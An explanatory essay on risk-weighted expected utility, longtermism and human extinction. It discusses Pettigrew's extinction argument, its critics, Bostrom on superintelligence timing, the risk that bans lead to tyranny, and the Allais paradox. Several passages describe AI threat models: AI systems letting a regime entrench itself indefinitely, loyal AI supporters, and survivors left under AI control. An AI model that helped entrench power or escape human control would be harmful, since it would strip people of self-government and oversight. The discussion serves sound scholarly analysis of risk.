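At k = 1.5, the weight on the miserable future rises by half, from 1 in 10 million to 1.5 in 10 million. The weight on the happy future falls from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 32 million, a more than 300-fold cut. So the reversal happens almost entirely because a risk-averse chooser in Buchak's theory gives so little weight to a small chance of something wonderful, and very little because of the extra weight on the worst case.

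To see when the order flips, consider what a gift to the Happy Future Fund changes. It raises both p and s by the same tiny fraction, which we can call d. The weight on the miserable future, k × s, rises by k × s × d. The weight on the happy future rises by about k × p^k × d, because raising a number by a tiny fraction raises its k-th power by k times that fraction. The two futures are equally far from zero, so the gain outweighs the loss only if

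p^k > s

When p is 10^−5 and s is 10^−7, the two sides are equal at 5k = 7, so k = 1.4. The middling future adds a little to the value of survival and raises the threshold to about 1.41. A donor with a k below that should give to the Happy Future Fund, and one with a higher k should prefer the Quiet End Foundation. The figures below are calculated from the model. The last column shows how much a gift to the Happy Future Fund changes REU compared with doing nothing.

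| k | Weight on the long happy future | Weight on the long miserable future | Effect of the Happy Future Fund (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (risk-neutral) | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 10 million | +1 billion |
| 1.2 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 8.3 million | +110 million |
| 1.4 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 7.1 million | +1.4 million |
| 1.5 | 1 in 32 million | 1 in 6.7 million | −8.9 million |
| 2 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 5 million | −18 million |

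For a donor with a k of 1.5, the REU of the world as it stands is about −10^12, and that of certain extinction within the century is 10^4. She would therefore prefer certain extinction to humanity carrying on, even though she believes that there is a 99% chance of a future somewhat better than nothing and that an extremely happy future is a hundred times as likely as an extremely miserable one. Pettigrew expects many readers to take conclusions like this as proof that something is wrong with longtermists' account of value, or with consequentialism, but one could equally suspect the decision rule.

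### How robust the result is

The numbers in the model are guesses, so Pettigrew varies them, starting with the chance of extinction. His own figure of 1 in 100 is deliberately low. In August 2022, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1 in 50, and the philosopher Toby Ord has put the chance over the next century at 1 in 6. For any k of 1.5 or more, the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead whatever the chance of extinction, because a higher chance shrinks p and s in the same proportion, and p^k therefore shrinks faster than s. Ord's estimate slightly lowers the threshold for k, from 1.41 to about 1.40.

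The size of the donation's effect on the probability of extinction doesn't matter much either. Pettigrew tries values from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100, and the order of the charities stays the same. A larger effect mostly multiplies the gain and the loss by the same amount.

Changing what counts as valuable has more effect. A longtermist might say that the art, science and philosophy of a flourishing civilization have value beyond the pleasure people take in them, and that nothing in a miserable future is bad in a corresponding way. That would raise the value of the long happy future without changing the value of the miserable one. Pettigrew finds that with k = 1.5, the Quiet End Foundation remains better as long as these goods multiply the value of the happy future by no more than about 2.5. (The formula gives a limit of about 2.85.) With k = 1.6, it remains better even if they make the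 happy future eight times as valuable.

Pettigrew argues that counting animals and artificial minds does not help the longtermist. If more beings can flourish in the good future, more can also suffer in the bad one, and multiplying every value by the same factor does not change what either decision rule recommends. If the added beings could exist only in the long futures, including them makes the happy and middling futures better and the miserable one worse, and Pettigrew finds that this widens the gap in favor of extinction. He also points out that farm animals became far more numerous and far worse off while human lives were improving, so the historical trend that longtermists rely on looks different once animals count.

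#### Charities that also improve the future

The result is fragile if the charities do more than change the chance of extinction. A real organization like the Happy Future Fund would probably also spend some of its money on improving how the future goes if humanity survives. Pettigrew lets both charities do this. In effect, each charity doubles the chance of the long happy future and divides the chance of the long miserable one by a number n.

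At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund ranks above the Quiet End Foundation almost as soon as n rises above 1. At k = 1.7, the Quiet End Foundation ranks higher until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it still ranks higher when n is 9. A small difference in risk aversion determines whether a modest improvement in the quality of the future is enough to make prevention worthwhile. Pettigrew acknowledges that the ranking is very sensitive in this range.

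#### The value of the middling future

The result depends heavily on the value of the middling future, which none of these checks varies on its own. That future has a probability of about 99%, which even a very risk-averse chooser barely discounts, so nearly all of its value counts in favor of survival. At 10^11 units, it adds about a tenth as much as the long miserable future subtracts. If it were worth slightly more than 10^12 units, preventing extinction would be the better choice at every k up to Buchak's limit.

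There are good reasons to think that the middling future should be worth more than 10^11 units. If it lasts a billion years with ten billion people alive at any time, that total makes an average year of life worth one hundred-millionth of a superb one, which is almost exactly neutral. That could be right if great misery cancels out nearly all the happiness, but the model includes no argument for this. In Pettigrew's first version, the same category includes a future in which people live as well as in the best case but die out after a thousand years. With ten billion people alive at a time, that future is worth 10^13 units, a hundred times the figure in the later model.

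Pettigrew's reply to another objection has the same weakness. A longtermist could say that it is good in itself for intelligent beings to exist. Pettigrew answers that humans are valuable for what they can do, such as making art and caring for one another, and that people in a long miserable future do not fulfil that potential. This may be a good reply for the miserable future, but it has less force for the middling future, where many people presumably do fulfil some of their potential. If their existence were worth even one ten-millionth as much as the long happy future, the middling future would be good enough to make prevention better for anyone within Buchak's limit.

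#### The chances of the extreme futures

The result also depends heavily on the chance of a long miserable future. If that chance were 1 in a million instead of 1 in 10 million, a k of only about 1.2 would turn a donor against prevention. If it were a little below 1 in 100 million, no k up to Buchak's limit would do so, because the middling future alone would outweigh the danger. The two estimates differ by a factor of about a hundred, and it is hard to imagine evidence that could show which is closer to the truth.

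The absolute chance of the long happy future matters too, even if that future stays a hundred times as likely as the miserable one. If the happy future has a 1% chance and the miserable one a 0.01% chance, k has to exceed about 2 before the order flips. If the chances are 10% and 0.1%, k has to exceed 3, which is beyond what Buchak considers reasonable. Longtermists who think that humanity has a decent chance of an excellent future can therefore accept REU, and the possibility of terrible suffering, and still favor preventing extinction. The argument is much more effective against those who concede that the excellent future is unlikely but say that it is worth pursuing because it would be so good.

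Someone who is not risk-averse can also reach this conclusion. Pettigrew notes that some people think pain can be much worse than pleasure can be good. In the later model, a risk-neutral donor would also switch to the Quiet End Foundation if the long miserable future were more than about a hundred times as bad as the long happy one is good.

### Whether anyone should hasten extinction

Pettigrew offers the argument as a challenge to longtermism and does not advise anyone to act on it. He also argues for a stronger version, on which even risk-neutral people ought to choose cautiously because their choices affect others who are risk-averse. He writes "I confess, I don't know" about the overall conclusion. He hopes readers will think harder about how risk should enter moral decisions, but will not redirect their donations or give up on effective altruism, the movement that tries to do the most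 good with a given amount of money.

In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) think that if significant risk aversion were justified, avoiding a long miserable future might be our overriding priority, but that this still wouldn't give us a reason to hasten extinction.

Their main point is that people could reduce the chance of misery more directly, by working against the things that might make a long future miserable, such as permanent totalitarianism, war, poverty and factory farming. Someone who makes the long miserable future less likely by one part in a trillion has to make another outcome more likely by the same amount. Whatever her attitude to risk, she does better if that outcome is a middling or happy future than if it is extinction. This work would also benefit people alive today.

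Pettigrew's comparison of the Happy Future Fund and the Quiet End Foundation leaves out charities that work only on improving the future. In Pettigrew's last check, both charities spend some of their money this way, but neither spends all of it. A third charity could work only on moving probability from the long miserable future to the middling one. For a donor with a k of 1.5, it would be as good as the Quiet End Foundation if it cut the chance of the miserable future by about 60% as much. A smaller cut is enough because this charity doesn't reduce the chance of a happy future.

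A defender of the Quiet End Foundation could reply that dangers like totalitarianism can always return and may be almost impossible to prevent over a billion years, whereas extinction would remove them for good. This reply is fair as far as it goes, and it makes the dispute an empirical one about which kind of work reduces the chance of misery more for the same money. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh respond that trying to bring about extinction would probably make misery more likely.

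They doubt that humanity could go extinct peacefully. Most people want sex and many want children, and even Les Knight, founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, admits that his movement would need everyone to comply, with no accidental births. The realistic ways to cause extinction are violent. People might burn fossil fuels as fast as possible in the hope of a climate catastrophe, build nuclear and biological weapons for a future war between great powers, or rush to develop an AI that could kill everyone. Any of these could fail to cause extinction and leave the survivors much worse off, in a hotter world without fuel reserves, in a world too hostile for cooperation, or under the control of AI systems.

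With the model's numbers, this objection succeeds even if the chance of a long miserable future rises only slightly. A donor with a k of 1.5 gains about 8.9 million units of REU from raising the chance of extinction by 1 in 100,000. An increase of about 6 in 10 trillion in the chance of a long miserable future cancels that gain. So if the methods created one long miserable future for every 17 million extinctions they caused, she would be better off doing nothing. Nobody could be confident that a war or a runaway AI would create such futures less often than that.

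Small side effects can also undo the case for preventing extinction. For a risk-neutral donor, a gift to the Happy Future Fund would be worthless if, in addition to the effect already in the model, one in every 100,000 extinctions it averted led to a long miserable future. Prevention has far more room for error than hastening extinction, but someone who takes the dangers of laboratory-made viruses seriously might reasonably wonder whether it has enough.

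#### Waiting to learn more

Longtermists have another reason to keep humanity going even if its prospects look poor. People who survive can learn more about whether the future is worth having, and they may become able to do good that they can't do now. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh use an unrealistic example with two planets to show that REU can undermine this reason too. There is a 30% chance that all civilizations become dystopias, worth −100 each, and a 70% chance that they all become utopias, worth 100 each. An extinct planet is worth 0. Humanity can end itself now, or wait to see whether it develops a technology that would let it prevent civilization from arising on the other planet. There is a 50% chance that the technology is feasible.

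With a k of 2, the gamble has an REU of −2 for one planet, since the dystopia gets a weight of 0.51 and the utopia 0.49. The chooser would therefore want both planets to be extinct. She will end civilization on this planet sooner or later, and one would expect her to wait for a chance to stop the gamble on the other. If she waits, there is a 50% chance that the technology works and both planets end up extinct, a 15% chance of a dystopia she cannot reach and a 35% chance of a utopia she cannot reach. Waiting halves the probability of both the dystopia and the utopia, but the weight on the dystopia falls only from 0.51 to about 0.28, while the weight on the utopia falls from 0.49 to about 0.12. The REU of waiting is −15.5, which is worse than −2, so she chooses to end humanity at once and leave the other planet to its gamble.

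This result is very strange because she considers the gamble unacceptable, yet under the rule she should not wait for a chance to prevent it. Somebody who only wanted to avoid great suffering would wait, because waiting halves the chance of a dystopia on the other planet. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open whether the result is a good reason to abandon REU. At the least, it shows that concern about suffering and aversion to risk can lead to opposite choices, so a person troubled by the thought of a long miserable future should check which of the two moves her.

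### What prevention is worth to a risk-averse person

Even if nobody has a reason to hasten extinction, risk aversion can remove most of the value that longtermists see in preventing it. At a k of 1.2, which is only slightly risk-averse, a gift to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a ninth of what it is worth to a risk-neutral donor. By expected utility, the gift is better than saving the hundred children by more than 100,000 to one. At a k of 1.4 the ratio is about 200 to one, and at 1.5 the gift does harm and saving the children is plainly better. A donor this risk-averse can decline to make the gift because she thinks it worsens the world's prospects, and give to the children or to work against totalitarianism instead, without wishing for anyone's death.

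The model treats hastening extinction as the opposite of preventing it, so a donor who thinks badly of one must think well of the other. Actual ways of doing either have other effects, which break this symmetry. Deflecting an asteroid does little besides keeping humanity alive. Preventing nuclear war also keeps humanity alive, but it prevents smaller wars that would leave survivors in a poorer and more brutal world as well. A donor with a k of 1.5 who accepted all the model's numbers would have reason to oppose deflecting the asteroid. She could still support the peace effort if, for every 17 million extinctions it averted, it also averted one long miserable future that would have followed a war. Her view of a ban on a dangerous technology would depend mainly on how likely a civilization is to become miserable after giving up the technology.

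## Whether a permanent ban is the safe choice

In the simple model, a ban guarantees the restrained civilization. A real ban would leave humanity's other dangers in place, and people would have to enforce it for as long as anyone might be able to build the technology. Enforcement might require a government too powerful for anyone to ever remove. If so, both options are gambles, and a risk-averse person has to compare how badly each could go to know which is more cautious.

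### Risky surgery for a fatal condition

The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks it is a mistake to compare building superintelligence to Russian roulette, as its opponents sometimes do. Someone who declines to play Russian roulette is safe, but humanity is not safe if it declines to build superintelligence.

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, prefers to compare humanity to a patient with advanced heart disease who is considering bypass surgery. She could die during the operation. Without it, she can expect to live several more months, with a small risk of dying each day that adds up over time. If the operation succeeds, she gains many years in better health. Whether she should have it depends partly on her tolerance for risk and on whether a more skilful surgeon is likely to become available.

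In this comparison, humanity's "condition" includes ordinary death and a continuing risk of extinction. About 170,000 people die every day, many from diseases that a superintelligence might learn to cure. Bostrom expects the risk of extinction to grow as other powerful technologies appear, and he thinks a superintelligence could reduce it by helping to prevent wars and counter new biological weapons.

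Under a permanent ban, people would go on dying of disease and old age. This loss is predictable, so it lowers g, the value of the restrained civilization, without making the ban a gamble. A lower g counts against the ban whatever one's attitude to risk. The reduction is large for someone who cares only about people alive today. Counting only those people, Bostrom calculates that building superintelligence could raise life expectancy even at a 97% chance of extinction.

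A permanent ban is still a gamble, because civilization could die out from other causes. If a civilization that gives up the technology has a 1% chance of dying out each century, its cumulative chance is about 10% after a thousand years and 63% after ten thousand. This counts against the ban only to the extent that the technology would reduce the risk, since a civilization that flourished with the technology but faced the same 1% risk would be no safer.

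Bostrom's critics object to his comparison with surgery. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom considers only people alive today and says nothing about consent, which a surgeon would need. A LessWrong commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* argued that Bostrom states the comparison without qualification, although it depends on strange modelling assumptions. In a note to the version of the paper he posted online, Bostrom advised readers not to fixate on the numbers and said he had left out the perspective of someone who wants to minimize the risk of extinction.

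From that perspective the comparison is much weaker. Everyone alive today has a fatal condition, but humanity may not, since new generations replace the old. The comparison also does not show that risk aversion favors the operation. In Bostrom's own models, people for whom extra years of life have diminishing value should usually wait somewhat longer before launching a superintelligence. The comparison does show that refusing the operation has its own dangers, which belong in the calculation.

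### Enforcing a ban for ever

Many critics of a ban worry about dangers that the ban itself would create. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways in which a pause in AI development could backfire, and several would make the world more violent or less free. Countries might accuse one another of cheating and go to war. A recession might persuade people that they can gain only at others' expense. An exemption for national security could move the work into the military, where it would be less open and might help someone stage a coup. The system for enforcing the pause could also push the world toward totalitarianism.

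Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced worldwide ban might eventually lead to a global totalitarian system. If enforcement is loose, development will continue in secret programs and in the least cooperative countries, so the people who build the technology will be those others least want to have it.

The economist Bryan Caplan raised the same problem long before anyone proposed a treaty on superintelligence. In a chapter of Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), he argued that there may be a trade-off between preventing totalitarianism and preventing other catastrophes, because people who believe the world faces a grave danger are readier to accept great sacrifices and radical measures. He gave the example of environmental policy. If separate treaties didn't work, countries might adopt a single broad one and use economic pressure on those that refused to join. They would then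 need an agency to administer it. Since environmental policy affects most of the economy, an agency strong enough to succeed would end up running much of what national governments now run. Caplan thought this would make world government substantially more likely, though not inevitable.

Caplan conceded that if humanity is doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism is the lesser evil. But he thought that people usually overrate such dangers, and that history shows moderation and inaction to be better policies than they seem at the time. His argument is weak against someone who has good evidence that a technology would kill everyone. It is stronger when the chance of catastrophe is modest or unknown, which is when supporters of a ban most need to appeal to risk aversion.

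#### The comparison with arms treaties

In *Isn't this handing too much power to governments?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a ban on superintelligence would not lead to tyranny. They say that governments already ban dangerous technologies such as chemical weapons, so one more ban would add very little to their power, and that nuclear arms treaties did not lead to totalitarianism. Their proposed treaty would also stop governments from building superintelligence, so it would not give the state a powerful tool.

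They also argue that a ban on AI research need not intrude on ordinary people much more than controls on nuclear technology do. Creating a cutting-edge AI system currently takes a huge number of specialized chips and a lot of electricity, so inspectors would be looking for a few very large facilities.

The arms treaties are good evidence that countries can ban a technology and remain free, but weaker evidence that such a ban will hold. The Soviet Union ran a large secret biological weapons program after joining the treaty of 1972, and several countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. The world survived these failures, but by Yudkowsky and Soares's account it would not survive one violation of a ban on superintelligence. That ban therefore has to be stricter than the treaties they compare it with, or some of the danger will remain.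 If a ban as loose as those treaties had a 10% chance of failing with fatal results, it would have only a 90% chance of being worth g.

A permanent ban could also become harder to enforce over time. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if chips and algorithms keep improving, people might be able to do meaningful AI development on a consumer laptop in ten years. They propose stopping these improvements now so that governments don't have to monitor every laptop later. But this means controlling research on algorithms as well as data centers, and research is much harder to inspect. Their solution may well work for decades, but a permanent ban has to work for as long as humanity lasts. Bostrom points out that Yudkowsky and Soares themselves seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. Their proposal is a much stronger case for stopping now than for giving up the technology forever.

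Other technologies might be harder to ban without tyranny, because how intrusive a ban has to be depends largely on how many people could break it. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, takes up Bostrom's earlier work, which considers a biological technology so powerful that a single malicious user could start a pandemic and kill billions. Bostrom argued that comprehensive surveillance and global governance would protect civilization against a wide range of such dangers, and that this reason for having them grows stronger roughly in proportion to the probability that the dangers exist. A commenter adds that Bostrom also discusses the downsides. A technology like this might be hard to ban without the apparatus of a police state.

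Advanced AI might help countries keep a ban for a very long time without a world government to enforce it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that "treaty bots" could verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties, which is difficult in international relations today. But a ban on advanced AI itself would probably rule out these bots, so countries would have to rely on inspectors and threats.

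### The option with the better bad outcomes

Risk aversion favors the option whose bad outcomes are less bad. As risk aversion (k) rises, an option loses more value if more weight shifts to its worse outcomes and if its outcomes are further apart. An option with a certain result loses no value. The calculation doesn't depend on which option is called a ban, so risk aversion can favor either building or banning a technology.

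#### When the ban is safe

Suppose building the technology has an 85% chance of bringing the flourishing future, a 10% chance of extinction, and a 5% chance of a long, miserable future worth −1. The ban yields 0.7 for certain. Building has the higher expected utility, 0.80 compared with 0.70.

With k = 2, the weight on the miserable future rises to 1 − 0.95², or about 0.10, and the weight on the flourishing future falls to 0.85², or about 0.72. The REU of building is

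−1 + 0.95² × 1 + 0.85² × 1 = 0.625

The ban is still worth 0.70, so a chooser with this k prefers it. Risk aversion favors the ban here, as its supporters expect, because building is the only option with bad outcomes.

A fairly small amount of the danger that Bostrom describes is enough to reverse this result. Suppose the figures for building already include every danger, and that humanity has some chance of dying out under the ban from other causes. The ban is then worth 0.7 times the square of the chance of survival. If the chance of dying out is more than about 5.5%, building is the better choice even at k = 2.

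#### When the ban can end in tyranny

Now suppose that building has a 40% chance of causing extinction and otherwise brings the flourishing future. The ban has a 90% chance of leading to a restrained civilization worth 0.9, but a 10% chance of leading to a lasting tyranny so miserable that it is worth −2. Expected utility narrowly favors the ban, 0.61 to 0.60. With k = 2,

Build: 0.6² × 1 = 0.36

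Ban: −2 + 0.9² × 2.9 = 0.349

Risk aversion now favors building a technology that has a 40% chance of killing everyone. Raising k from 1 to 2 moves 24 percentage points of weight to the worse outcome under building, but only 9 under the ban. However, the tyranny is 2.9 units worse than the restrained civilization, while extinction is only 1 unit worse than the flourishing future. The ban therefore loses slightly more value, about 0.26 units compared with 0.24.

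This result is sensitive to the exact numbers. A person with a k between 1 and about 1.8 would still choose the ban, while at Buchak's limit of 2.585, building is worth about 0.27 and the ban about 0.21. A risk-neutral person builds if the chance of tyranny is above 10.3%, and a person with a k of 2 builds if it is above 9.8%, so this degree of risk aversion changes the choice only between those two figures. The result also requires the tyranny to be extremely bad. If it were worth −1, the ban would be worth about 0.54 at k = 2 and would be clearly better than building.

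Risk aversion does not always favor avoiding the option with the worst possible outcome. Suppose that building has only a 20% chance of causing extinction, and that the tyranny is worth −0.3 instead of −2. The ban still has the worse worst case, so maximin favors building. Expected utility also favors building, 0.80 to 0.78. But at k = 2 the ban is ahead, 0.672 to 0.64, because the tyranny is only slightly worse than extinction and half as likely.

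| Building | Ban | Expected utility (build, ban) | REU at k = 2 (build, ban) | Risk aversion favors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% at −1, 10% at 0, 85% at 1 | 0.7 for certain | 0.80, 0.70 | 0.625, 0.70 | The ban |
| 40% at 0, 60% at 1 | 10% at −2, 90% at 0.9 | 0.60, 0.61 | 0.36, 0.349 | Building |
| 20% at 0, 80% at 1 | 10% at −0.3, 90% at 0.9 | 0.80, 0.78 | 0.64, 0.672 | The ban |

#### When the ban removes both extremes

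Pettigrew used his figures for the four futures to compare extinction with survival, but they can also be used to evaluate a ban. If the long happy future and the long miserable one both require the technology, a permanent ban shifts their probability to the middling future. Humanity then has a 99% chance of a middling future and a 1% chance of extinction within the century.

| Option | Expected utility | REU at k = 1.5 |
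|---|---|---|
| Ban | About 10^11 | About 10^11 |
| Certain extinction | 10^4 | 10^4 |
| No ban | About 10^14 | About −1.1 × 10^12 |

By expected utility, carrying on without a ban is about a thousand times better than the ban. At k = 1.5, however, the ban is best, certain extinction is second and carrying on is last. So the person who preferred the Quiet End Foundation to the Happy Future Fund has an option she likes better than extinction, and it doesn't require anyone to die. She prefers the ban to carrying on whenever her k is above about 1.37.

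At k = 1.5, she prefers the ban only if it removes at least about 21% of the long miserable future's probability. Giving up the long happy future loses her about 3.2 × 10^11 units, because that future is worth 10^19 and gets a weight of 1 in 32 million. Removing the long miserable future altogether gains her 1.5 × 10^12 units.

The ban must do more to be better than certain extinction. The middling future is worth only about 10^11 units to her, too little to make up for much remaining danger. She prefers extinction to the ban unless the ban cuts the probability of the long miserable future to less than about 7% of what it was.

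In absolute terms, 21% of 1 in 10 million is about 1 in 50 million, so her choice between the ban and carrying on depends on whether the ban lowers the chance of lasting misery by that much. If enforcing the ban raised the chance at all, the ban would be worse than doing nothing. Pettigrew's example of the miserable future is humanity enslaved to serve a small oligarchy. People have enslaved one another for thousands of years with very simple technology, and it isn't obvious that giving up any particular machine would prevent it.

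### How likely lasting misery is

Tyrannies have been common, but no totalitarian one has lasted a century. Whether a permanent ban is the safe choice depends on whether the technology or the enforcement of the ban would be more likely to make one last.

#### Advanced AI as a means of making tyranny last

The most recent arguments concern AI. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes ways AI could let a group lock in its values and a regime entrench itself for an extremely long time. Rulers would find it much easier to secure permanent loyalty from AI supporters than from human ones. They might also be able to make commitments that bind them indefinitely, such as an irrevocable promise to retaliate against an attack even if retaliating hurt them too. A world government with these tools and no rivals could keep the same constitution for a very long time.

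*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) adds that AI could let a small group control a population without needing millions of willing functionaries. Regimes have often fallen at moments of weakness, such as the death of a dictator, but AI systems would be hard to "kill".

Caplan's history shows why that matters. Stalin and Mao ruled until they died, and their regimes were most secure while they were starving millions of people. The regimes softened under new leaders who were unwilling to keep sacrificing so many lives. Khrushchev released most of the slave labourers, Deng moved China toward markets, and Gorbachev's moderate reforms escalated until the Soviet Union collapsed. Caplan concludes that better surveillance alone would not make totalitarianism last, since regimes already kept whole nations in fear by jailing a few thousand dissidents a year. He worries more about technologies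 that solve the problem of succession, such as brain scans that expose secret sceptics within the party, or medicine that keeps a dictator alive. A loyal AI system that never dies would solve that problem more completely than anything on his list.

This is a strong argument for a ban on advanced AI because it suggests that AI is the most dangerous tool a tyrant could have. It applies much less to other technologies, since giving up nuclear weapons or engineered viruses would do little to shorten a dictatorship.

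#### World government as a means of making tyranny last

According to Caplan, the existence of freer countries also weakened totalitarian regimes. High officials could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier, and they lost faith in their own system. A regime could cut itself off, but then it would fall behind its neighbors and might eventually lose to them. A world government could stagnate without falling behind anyone, and stagnation might even make it more stable, because "Avoid all change" is an easy rule to follow. A world authority that existed to stop research would already be following part of that rule.

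According to Caplan, Bostrom suggested to him that a democratic world government might protect people from a totalitarian one better than the present system does. Caplan replied that any world government would probably start out democratic, but that if it later decayed, there would be no free countries left to provide a safety valve.

The danger from a ban therefore depends mostly on who enforces it. If many independent countries keep a treaty, any tyrants among them still have freer neighbors and still have to find successors. If a world government enforces the ban on itself too, it has no neighbors but still has to find successors. The worst arrangement is a single government that forbids the technology to everyone else and keeps it for itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* warns of a similar outcome, in which overcorrection leads to a totalitarian regime locked in by the power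 of AI. The treaty that Yudkowsky and Soares propose is designed to avoid that arrangement by binding governments too, but one government that cheated successfully would be enough to bring it about.

#### The estimates

Caplan, one of the few people to have estimated the danger, gave a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and last for a thousand years or more. His estimate drops to 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and rises to 25% if only one country remains. He also considered cheap and accurate genetic screening for personality, which a regime could use to weed out independent minds. He put the chance of lasting totalitarianism at 3% if parents are free to decide how to use the screening and at 10% if governments regulate it extensively.

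Bryan Caplan's 2008 estimates of the risk of lasting global totalitarianism depend far more on politics than on technology. The number of countries changes the risk by a factor of 250, while who controls genetic screening changes it by a factor of about three. If he is right, someone who wants to avoid lasting tyranny should care more about how the world enforces a ban than about which technology it bans. But in 2008 he had no reason to consider loyal AI systems that could run a state, and these might make technology matter more.

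The numbers are one economist's guesses, based on a handful of regimes from a single century. Caplan said he was hazarding an answer despite "the complexity and guesswork inherent in answering this question". He defended explicit probabilities because they clarify debate and force people to revise their views when new evidence appears. In a 2008 post on the economics site Econlib, he wrote that he had never lost a night's sleep over the possibility that campaigns against global warming or asteroids would end in totalitarianism, though he thought it worth considering from a world-historic perspective.

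Pettigrew assumes a 1 in 10 million chance of the long miserable future, so that figure has even less support. Caplan's 5% is 500,000 times larger, but the two figures are for different events, since Caplan's regime has to last only a thousand years and Pettigrew's lasts a billion.

The shorter disaster still matters on Pettigrew's scale. Ten billion people living in constant pain for a thousand years would be worth −10^13 units. A 5% chance of this would subtract 5 × 10^11 from expected value, half as much as the long miserable future does in his model. Life under most tyrannies would probably be far less bad than constant pain, though.

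Writers on astronomical suffering, or s-risk, consider disasters much larger than a tyranny over human beings. Their worst cases usually involve enormous numbers of animals or artificial minds. Pettigrew mentions artificial intelligences that live as badly as factory-farmed animals do now. A ban on advanced AI would rule out most of these cases, since the victims could not exist without the technology. Factory farming would continue, though, and a restrained civilization that kept it for a billion years might contain more misery than happiness even without a tyrant. But writers on s-risk mostly describe how such futures could come about, which doesn't establish what probabilities to use when choosing between a ban and the technology.

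The arguments about AI and lock-in have the same limitation. They give good reasons to think that a regime with advanced AI could last a very long time, but they don't show how likely such a regime is to come to power. Since the ban removes one danger and may create another, anyone applying REU would need the probability of each.

#### Whether lasting tyranny is worse than extinction

Even small probabilities of tyranny can affect the choice. Suppose a person puts the chance of extinction from building the technology at 10% and values a restrained civilization at 0.9. If the ban is safe, a risk-neutral person with these views is indifferent, while a risk-averse person with a k of 2 prefers the ban, 0.90 to 0.81.

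Suppose that enforcing the ban raises the chance of a single world government by ten percentage points, and that without the ban the number of countries would not fall. On Caplan's figures, this adds about 2.5 points to the chance of lasting totalitarianism. If she thinks such a regime is as much worse than extinction as the flourishing future is better, the ban is worth about 0.806 to her at k = 2. That is slightly less than the 0.81 from building, so the added risk of totalitarianism cancels the advantage that risk aversion gave the ban.

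That calculation assumes the regime is worse than extinction, which Caplan thought possible but did not assert. He quoted the passage in *1984* about a world of fear and torment that grows more merciless as it refines itself, and wondered whether an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than the end of humanity. But he also expected that drugs or genetic engineering could make a population so docile that its rulers would no longer need extreme brutality, as in *Brave New World*. The people living in that future might be fairly content, though many others would find it horrifying. If she values that future at 0.2 instead of −1, the ban is worth about 0.87 and she supports it again.

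## The view that risk to total value should carry no extra weight

Anyone who compares banning a technology with building it has to value the possible outcomes, for example by deciding whether a lasting tyranny is worth −1 or 0.2. A chooser who uses risk-weighted expected utility (REU) also gives the worse outcomes more weight than their probability. Many philosophers and economists think this extra weight is a mistake. On their view, correct values already include everything that is bad about tyranny or extinction, so people should choose the option with the highest expected value. A ban may still be right, but only because the technology is very dangerous or because a restrained civilization would be nearly as good as a flourishing one.

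On this view, any diminishing value is already counted in the judgment of how good the outcomes are. Once outcomes are measured on a scale of value, a loss of 0.1 is exactly as bad as a gain of 0.1 is good, so a risk-neutral person sees no reason to give the loss more weight.

Suppose that building has a 40% chance of causing extinction and that a ban is worth 0.5 for certain. Building has an expected value of 0.6, so a risk-neutral person builds. For a risk-averse person with k = 2, building is worth 0.36, so they prefer the ban. Defenders of risk neutrality have to show that the risk-averse person has made a mistake.

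### The sure-thing principle

Their oldest argument rests on the sure-thing principle. If two options have the same result in some circumstances, then that result, whatever it is, should make no difference to the choice between them. The French economist Maurice Allais found a pair of choices in which most people break this principle. A ticket is drawn at random from a hundred, and the prizes, as Mogensen sets them out, are these:

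| Option | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5 million | $0 |

People tend to pick the safe option in the first choice and the risky one in the second. Within each choice, both options pay the same on the first 89 tickets. On the last 11, each option's prizes are the same in the first choice as in the second. According to the sure-thing principle, anyone who picks the safe option in one choice should therefore pick it in the other. No way of valuing the three prizes makes both of these common picks maximize expected utility.

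REU can fit both. *Risk writ large* (Thoma and Weisberg 2017) gives Buchak's numbers, which assign values of 0, 1 and 2 to the three prizes and use k = 2. In the first choice, the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one 0.9901. In the second, the risky option is worth 0.02 and the safe one 0.0121. The chance of $5 million adds 0.01 to the risky option's value in both choices. The extra 1% chance of getting nothing lowers its value by about 0.02 in the first choice, where the alternative is a certain $1 million, but by only about 0.002 in the second, where the chooser will probably get nothing anyway. Under expected utility, it would lower the value by 0.01 in both.

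Buchak (2017), in *Replies to Commentators*, defends the pattern by giving the reasons people have for it. In the first choice, the safe option guarantees a much higher minimum. In the second, both options have the same minimum, so one might as well go for the larger prize. She thinks a rational person can care about such features of a whole gamble, as well as about each ticket separately. The philosopher James Joyce thinks the popular choices instead come from irrational habits, such as treating the certain million as already one's own and then overrating its loss.

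The evidence on why people choose this way is thin. Buchak cites a 1968 study in which about 40% of the subjects made the Allais choices. In one experiment 80% found the argument for those choices more logical than the argument against them, and in another 50% did. In a 2003 study with health outcomes instead of money, 14 of 38 people made the Allais choices, and seven of them explained both choices. Two gave reasons like Buchak's, two gave reasons like Joyce's, and three mixed the two kinds.

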